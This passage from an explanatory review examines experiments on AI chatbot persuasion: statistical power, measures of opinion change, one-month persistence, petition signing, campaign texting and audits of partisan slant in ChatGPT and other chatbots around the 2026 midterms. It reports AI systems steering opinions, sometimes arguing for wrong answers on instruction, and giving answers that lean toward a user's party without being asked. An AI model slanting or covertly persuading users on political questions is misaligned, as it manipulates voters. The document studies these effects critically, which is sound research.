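The experiment was too small to support this reasoning. Its largest coefficient, for Democrats who discussed the Lacey Act or zoning with the conservative chatbot, was 1.44, with a standard error of about 0.38. If 60 per cent of those Democrats had no prior knowledge, the standard error would be about 0.49 for them and 0.60 for the rest, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 0.77. The difference would then have to be about 2.2, which is larger than the whole effect, for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Prior knowledge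 could have halved the chatbot's influence, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

Scoring "don't know" as 0, between "Moderately Disagree" at −1 and "Moderately Agree" at 1, would also distort a simple comparison of how far the two groups moved. Suppose a man who moderately agrees with keeping the Lacey Act and a woman who doesn't know both end up moderately disagreeing. His change counts as two steps and hers as one, even though his two answers are adjacent on the questionnaire and she has formed a new view. She could move at most three steps, whereas someone who began at "Strongly Disagree" could move six.

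Comparing each group with similar people who used the neutral chatbot would avoid most of this distortion, but the groups would be very small because only about 50 people from each party talked to each chatbot. The test shows that people with no knowledge of the issue can be persuaded, but not whether they are easier to persuade than others.

### Expertise and confidence

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which knowledge and confidence had different effects on persuasion. Participants answered 30 factual questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in the one they chose from 0 to 100 per cent. They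 then discussed five of the questions by text, in most cases with an AI that argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, right or wrong.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were a little more accurate and confident on questions from that field. Across the three fields combined, self-rated expertise had no detectable relationship with how easily the AI persuaded them (p = .40). In probability, those who rated themselves as more expert were slightly easier to persuade, but one such result among three tests could well be chance.

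Confidence in the particular answer predicted resistance to persuasion in all four experiments. When people had the right answer and an AI argued for the wrong one, Jones and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 82 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident and 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. Confidence made less difference when people were wrong and the AI argued for the right answer. It then persuaded 83 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident and 77 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident, a difference that could be due to chance.

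In these experiments, people's self-rated expertise in a field only weakly predicted how confident they were in their answers. Each step up in expertise went with only about one percentage point more confidence.

Only 3 per cent of the expertise ratings were "Advanced", however, so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts. How good people think they are at physics is also a poor measure of whether they have ever thought about the billiard ball. Freeder and colleagues likewise found that knowledge of the particular issue predicted stable political opinions much better than general knowledge did. A question about the particular topic, like the one Xu and colleagues asked, might have predicted resistance better.

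It is also unclear whether the findings apply to attitudes. Someone who is unsure about a fact has good reason to defer to an AI that probably knows it, but she has less reason to defer on whether couples should be able to choose a covenant marriage, because the answer depends partly on her own values. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to politics and ethics, where people hold views that are part of their identity. The experiments are good evidence that confidence helps people resist AI on factual questions, but only suggestive evidence that it does so for opinions.

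### How much room people have to move

The same experiments also show how much the answer depends on the measure of persuasion. In the second experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, it was about the correct answer the participant had been most confident in. Participants in the second experiment and half of those in the third weren't told whether their answers were correct, so these two groups are comparable. The ranges below cover AIs with different records of accuracy.

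| Measure | Unsure participants | Confident participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence beforehand | 23% | 95% |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 88–90% | 38–48% |
| Expected to switch by chance | About 39% | About 3% |
| Movement towards the AI's answer | 43–46 points | 35–42 points |
| Furthest possible movement | About 62 points | About 98 points |
| Share of that distance covered | 70–75% | 36–43% |

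Unsure people adopted the AI's answer about twice as often as confident people, a gap of about 45 percentage points, but many of them would have switched without any argument. Jones and colleagues estimate these switches by assuming that someone with no confidence in either answer would switch half the time and someone who is certain never would. Subtracting the expected switches reduces the gap to about 10 points.

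The two groups also look similar when compared by how far their confidence moved. The researchers placed both answers on one 100-point scale, from complete confidence in the participant's answer to complete confidence in the AI's. An unsure person starts near the middle and can move only about 62 points towards the AI's answer, while a confident person can move about 98. As a share of the available distance, the unsure group again moved nearly twice as far.

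These are different questions, and each measure answers one of them. A campaign that wants votes cares how many people switch sides. A researcher who wants to know whether a weak prior makes people give more weight to a message should look at the share of the distance, which is the fraction in the Bayesian formula. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the AI was right about half of the questions in the first column and wrong about all of those in the second.)

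Starting positions cause a similar problem in experiments on attitudes. In the Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, each AI moved people without an extreme opinion by about 11 points, assuming the two sides were equally persuasive. Strong opponents of the measure moved about 15 points towards support, and strong supporters moved only about 6 points the other way.

Extreme opinions therefore did not reliably protect people from persuasion. The opponents may have moved further than people in the middle because they began further from the AI's position. But distance cannot fully explain the results, because supporters also began far from the position of the AI they talked to, and they moved least. Supporters may have held firmer views, or the case against the measure may have been weaker than the case for it. The experiment was also small, so differences of a few points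 may be noise, and how extreme an opinion is is an imperfect measure of how strongly it is held.

The average movement also depends on how many participants already agree with the AI. In conversations about the earlier questions in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence moved 53 points towards the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with the participant. When it agreed, confidence in the shared answer fell by 8 points, probably because people who are nearly certain have little room to become more certain. If half the participants agreed with the AI and half disagreed, the average movement would be about 22 points towards the AI's answer.

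The same arithmetic applies to a divisive policy. If half the participants already support it strongly, an AI arguing for it can move only the other half. On an obscure law, most people start in the middle and have room to move in either direction. The average effect could be larger for the law even if every opponent of the policy moved further than anyone did on the law.

### Points and standard deviations

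When effects are measured in standard deviations, people unfamiliar with an issue can look easier to persuade just because their answers cluster together. The coefficients that Fisher and colleagues report can mislead in the same way, even though they are not in standard deviations, because ordinal logistic regression measures a shift relative to how much people's answers vary for other reasons. If the chatbot moves two groups equally far, but changes of opinion vary half as much in one group, that group's coefficient will be about twice as large. Anyone comparing coefficients between people with and without prior knowledge would therefore need to check the raw answers as well.

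Neither problem affects Xu and colleagues' result, because their −0.19 is measured in steps on the answer scale. If studies reported both points and standard deviations, readers could see when a difference comes only from the spread of answers.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Some participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. This is a problem in any persuasion experiment, but it could be worse among people without an opinion. A committed supporter of gun control has a view of her own to report, while someone who has just learned what unilateralism is may treat the second question as a test of whether he read the chatbot's replies.

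The instructions in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues could have encouraged this. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot to learn more about the subject, then asked how knowledgeable they now were just before asking for their opinion again. Participants did not know that some chatbots had a slant, so they had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to resist the slant.

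Even a modest difference in compliance would look like a difference in persuasion. Suppose 20 per cent of people without a prior view and 5 per cent of people with one repeat the chatbot's position to be helpful. If each of them shifts their answer by 25 points, compliance adds 5 points to the first group's average and 1.25 to the second's. The results would show a gap of nearly 4 points even if nobody had changed their mind. A control group with a neutral chatbot does not remove this gap, because compliant people there have no slanted position to repeat.

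Researchers could estimate the size of this problem by telling a random half of participants that the chatbot is expected to have no influence. If participants unfamiliar with the issue changed their opinions much less in that half than in the other, some of the apparent persuasion in the other half was probably compliance.

### Familiarity is not randomly assigned

Xu and colleagues did not randomly assign familiarity, so its apparent effect may come from something correlated with it, such as regularly drinking raw milk or having a scientific education. Statistical adjustment can account only for the characteristics they measured.

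An experimenter could instead assign knowledge, by sending half the participants a neutral briefing on the Lacey Act a week before they all talk to a slanted chatbot. If the briefing reduced the chatbot's influence, knowledge would be the likely cause. But the briefing would also cover some of the facts the chatbot used, so participants might be harder to persuade because their priors were firmer or because they had already heard those facts (pretreatment). Separating these explanations would require a third group whose briefing left out those facts.

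Measuring familiarity with one question causes an error in the other direction. People interpret "familiar" differently, and the same person may choose a neighbouring answer on another day. If half of the variation in answers is such noise, a true change of −0.20 per step will appear as about −0.10. A null result based on a single familiarity question is therefore weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference.

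### Sixteen times as many people

Most experiments have enough participants to detect that an AI persuades people, but far too few to detect who is easier to persuade. If an AI moves the half of a sample that is unfamiliar with an issue by 6.25 points and the familiar half by 3.75, the average effect is 5 points. The unfamiliar half moves two-thirds further, which would matter a great deal to a campaign, but the difference between the halves is only 2.5 points, half the average effect.

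As in the campaign experiments, the difference also has twice the standard error of the average effect. With N people, split equally between an AI and a control group, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Each half of the sample contains N/2 people, so the standard error within each half is larger by a factor of √2. Subtracting one half's effect from the other's multiplies it by √2 again, which gives

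$$\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The difference is also only half the size of the average effect, so it stands out from the noise a quarter as clearly. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample, researchers need 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 780 people give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect, and about 12,500 give the same chance of detecting the difference.

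An obscure subject increases the required sample further, because too few participants know anything about it. If nine in ten have never heard of the Lacey Act, the comparison depends mainly on the remaining tenth, and the experiment needs almost three times as many people, about 35,000. A subject that roughly half the participants know would be a better choice. Samples of this size are possible, since the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants.

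Small samples also exaggerate the differences that reach statistical significance. In the example from Fisher and colleagues, the difference between people with and without prior knowledge would have to exceed about 1.5 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.5, the researchers would usually miss it, and when they did detect it, their estimate would be at least three times its true size. Xu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the summaries' average effects, so their result may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

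### Pooling the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants to get 12 estimates of how persuasive AI is compared with humans. On average the two were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The estimates varied a great deal, and chance explained only about a quarter of the variation.

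Hölbling and colleagues tested whether domain explained this variation by grouping the studies into politics, health and everything else. Domain alone made no significant difference. A model that combined domain with the type of AI and the form of conversation explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. But with three domains, three families of AI and two forms of conversation, such a model would fit six coefficients to only 12 estimates, so it could match them closely even if most of the pattern were accidental.

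The domains are also a poor guide to familiarity, since an old dispute and an obscure law would both count as politics. The analysis includes two comparisons of 300 people each from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Both are classed as politics, so comparing domains can't show any difference between well-known and less-known topics in that study.

The main problem, which a finer classification would not solve, is that the analysis measures the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Suppose both move people by 12 points on obscure issues and by 6 on familiar ones. Unfamiliarity would double the effect, but the difference between AI and humans would be zero on both kinds of issue, so the meta-analysis would find no effect of domain. Its result for domain is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that weak priors enlarge the effect.

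Pooling would be more useful if researchers combined individual participants' answers, compared people who began at the same position, and used ratings of familiarity and confidence that people gave before they saw any message. Researchers could start with the public data from Gallegos and colleagues, which include people's ratings of their own knowledge.

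## How long the shifts last and what happens outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments measured people's views again within minutes, too soon to show whether the new views had become lasting attitudes. Fisher and colleagues chose the most obscure subjects but measured only immediate effects, as PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political* points out. The experiments with later follow-ups often used much better-known issues and candidates.

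### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants in the first of their British experiments again after a month. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The immediate effect was about 10 points out of 100, so roughly 4 points were left. For the American experiment on Harris and Trump, David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, told the news agency AFP that a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A third of the 2.9-point gap is about 1 point. (Rand put the British share at around half, which is higher than the preprint's figures.)

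The slightly larger British share is weak evidence that shifts on unfamiliar issues last longer, even though many of the 707 British issues were surely less familiar than Donald Trump. The American share is a fraction of a very small shift, so an error of half a point in the later measurement would change it from a third to a half or a sixth.

Both shares are also averages over people with and without a prior view, and the same average can result from very different outcomes. Suppose a conversation moves 100 people by 10 points each, and a month later the average shift is 4 points. Everyone may have kept 4 points of the shift, or 40 people may have kept all of it while 60 lost it. If most of the 40 had no opinion beforehand, the conversation gave them an attitude, but if most of the 60 had none, they were repeating what they had just read.

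It isn't obvious whether shifts in opinion last longer on familiar or unfamiliar issues. Someone who has supported a policy for years can return to her old reasons once the chatbot's arguments fade. Someone new to the issue has no earlier view to return to and may hear nothing more about the subject all month, but she also has little reason to think about it again, so she may forget her new opinion. A second interview that left out "don't know" as an answer could miss this, because she might guess.

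### Eight weeks with a chatbot that disagrees

The follow-ups still began with conversations that researchers had paid people to have. In November 2026 Kalla and colleagues reported a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

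People may resist arguments that turn up during ordinary use, or they may seldom meet them. Suppose a quarter of the users raised the policy at some point, the chatbot then moved them by the full 0.36, and 38 per cent of that shift survived until the final survey. The average effect over all users would be

$$0.25 \times 0.36 \times 0.38 \approx 0.034$$

In that case the chatbot was as persuasive as in the laboratory, and the whole gap came from people not raising the topic and from forgetting. If every user had discussed the policy every week, the same 0.034 would be strong evidence that people dismiss such arguments. In Zaller's terms, the first explanation is low reception and the second is low acceptance.

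An effect this small is also hard to measure. With 3,160 people split evenly between two groups, and no adjustment for their earlier answers, the standard error would be about 0.036 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of 0.034. Adjusting for earlier answers would reduce the standard error, but probably not enough to distinguish this effect from one half or twice as large.

The single conversation's advantage probably doesn't come from the AI being open about trying to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on people who believed conspiracy theories, in which warning them that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with only 3.8 when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A chatbot that slips in a remark while helping with something else may have less room for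 evidence, although an AI that wrote about half as many words did not lose its effect in the same way.

The field experiment is a poor guide to how AI affects people with no view, because the chatbot needed a view to argue against. Some participants may have picked a side only because a questionnaire asked them to, but the average effect doesn't show how much those participants shifted. Someone who has never thought about a policy will seldom bring it up with a chatbot, so she might hear no slanted argument about it in eight weeks. When she does ask, it may be while she is filling in her ballot. The average effect across all users could then be tiny even if the effect on people who ask just before voting is large.

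### Signing a petition

A stated view also matters less if it never affects what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. In the treatment group, an AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of the petitions, while the control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

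The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also became more likely to let a donation go to that organisation instead of another charity, by 11.3 and 6.1 points. In the second experiment, the large change in behaviour came with only a modest change in attitudes, as support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

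The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The estimates are also imprecise. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions, 0.18 is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also all increased signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

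The results on information are stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions. In the first experiment, telling the AI to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount under both. In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. New facts are the best-supported explanation for shifts in opinion, but they did not seem to be what got people to act.

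Exploratory analyses suggest that this is because attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compare this to the distinction campaigners draw between persuading people and mobilising them. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. Trump's supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to the AI for Trump than after talking to the AI for Harris, and the reverse was true of Harris's supporters. Changes in candidate preference came mostly from supporters of the opposing candidate. The effect on voting intentions did not replicate in Canada, where neither AI clearly made its own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote.

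The petition study would count people who had never considered a cause as non-supporters, along with its opponents, and the published results do not separate the two. If people new to the cause behave like other non-supporters, an AI could make them more favourable to a petition without getting many of them to sign it. That could be because their new opinions are shallow, but it could equally be because they hold firm new opinions on a subject they don't care much about.

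Unlike signing, voting on an obscure ballot measure requires no mobilising when people are already at the polling station for a presidential race. The measure is on the same ballot paper, so a slight preference for one side is enough. Few of the experiments come close to testing this, since even the election studies recorded voting intentions. Rand cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

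### Who has these conversations?

Sceptics argue that laboratory studies overstate AI's real influence because participants give the AI attention it might not get elsewhere. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues partly agree. They paid people to engage with an AI and acknowledge that such engagement may be hard to obtain outside a paid survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning, accounting for both of Zaller's steps, reception and acceptance.

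The first step, getting people into a conversation, can shrink an effect enormously. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports one political firm's claim that it sent more than 3 million text messages during the 2026 American midterm campaign and that these led to more than 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or about 12 per thousand messages. Even if each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average effect would be only 0.12 points per message. (Some voters presumably received several messages, so the share of voters who replied would be higher than 12 per thousand.) The voters who reply to a campaign's texts also probably have some interest in its subject.

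Many people also start political conversations with a chatbot themselves. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from Princeton, cites surveys that put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the question. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users before the midterms, in which 36 per cent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. The share among voters in general would be far lower, because these people were taking part in a study and already used chatbots regularly.

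Whether a chatbot recommends a candidate depends on what the user tells it. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of the conversations in which users had shared their political positions, and Claude did so in 40 per cent. When users asked for a choice without sharing any views, only Grok made recommendations with any regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. Voters with opinions can therefore get advice based on them, while voters without any are more likely to get a description of the candidates, and any slant will be in what that description includes and stresses.

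The Princeton researchers measured such slants in the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states with close Senate races. They put the same questions to each account with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and off, and had two other AI models rate the answers for partisan slant. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The format may explain the contrast with the Yale figure, since the Princeton team sent fixed questions while Yale's participants talked to the chatbots as they liked.

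Answers that lean towards the user's own party would mostly reinforce existing views. That lean is no reason to expect opinions to shift among people without a party or a view. The audit also measured only the text of the answers, not what readers thought afterwards.

These slants can also change without any announcement. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those favoured Democrats. Before the vote, 78 per cent of the answers about whom to vote for had cited an official source of voting information, but none did afterwards. The questions were now in the past tense, so their wording may explain some of the change.

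### Slight slants where nobody answers back

Those who worry about AI's influence can accept that most people ignore political chatbots and that the eight-week effect was small. They argue that the greatest influence may come from slight, unintended slants on subjects where people hear no competing message. A chatbot's slanted answer about the Lacey Act may be the only account a person ever reads, whereas people also hear about the minimum wage from the news, political parties and their neighbours.

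The Princeton audit and the default summaries of little-known protests provide good support for the first premise, that slants arise without anyone asking for them. The summaries provided only weak evidence for the second, that such answers can change opinions. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice conversation experiment with 616 people, even the version of GPT-4o that was not told to persuade shifted opinions compared with a control group. The shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with it, so the effect was not limited to people with no position to defend. *Just the Facts* also found that removing the aim of persuading, while keeping the facts and counterarguments, did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot meant only to inform people can therefore persuade them, at least long enough for the change to show up in a questionnaire.

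Whether slight effects add up over time is much less certain. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which long exposure to slanted newspapers and broadcasters influenced people's decisions, and the online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that AI could become very influential through long interaction. But the total depends on how each effect fades. Suppose a chatbot nudges someone by 1 point a month, and each month she keeps 40 per cent of her accumulated shift. Her total approaches 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If instead the 40 per cent that survives the first month is permanent, she will have moved 5.4 points after twelve nudges. The one-month follow-ups fit both patterns, and only a later measurement could tell them apart. The eight-week experiment is a better test of repeated use, and its result suggests that effects don't add up, but it involved deliberate arguments against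 an existing view. Repeated influence may also be rare on unfamiliar issues, since few people ask about an obscure law every month.

The remaining premise is that a slant is more powerful when there is no rival message. Older experiments support this for human messages, since hearing the other side often cancelled the effect of a frame. For AI, the nearest evidence is about attacks on the messenger. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message that the model was biased against their own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. The experiment did not test a counterargument, which would tell a person what a chatbot had left out about the Lacey Act rather than only that it was biased.

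Chatbots can have very little information about local elections. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an American organisation that encourages people to stand for office, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) about a candidate for the board of the Denver area's transit district. When people asked about the race, chatbots often gave uncertain answers or denied that the office existed. The candidate then got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, because the site would not otherwise list the race. If he had been able to list only himself, a voter's chatbot might have had only one side's material to draw on. Nobody measured whether the profiles changed any votes.

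The claim that slight slants matter most where people hear no opposing view is plausible in each of its parts, but none of the studies described here tested it as a whole. A direct test would give people the same slightly slanted answer on an obscure issue, let a random half hear from the other side during the following weeks, and then ask everyone again with "don't know" among the options.
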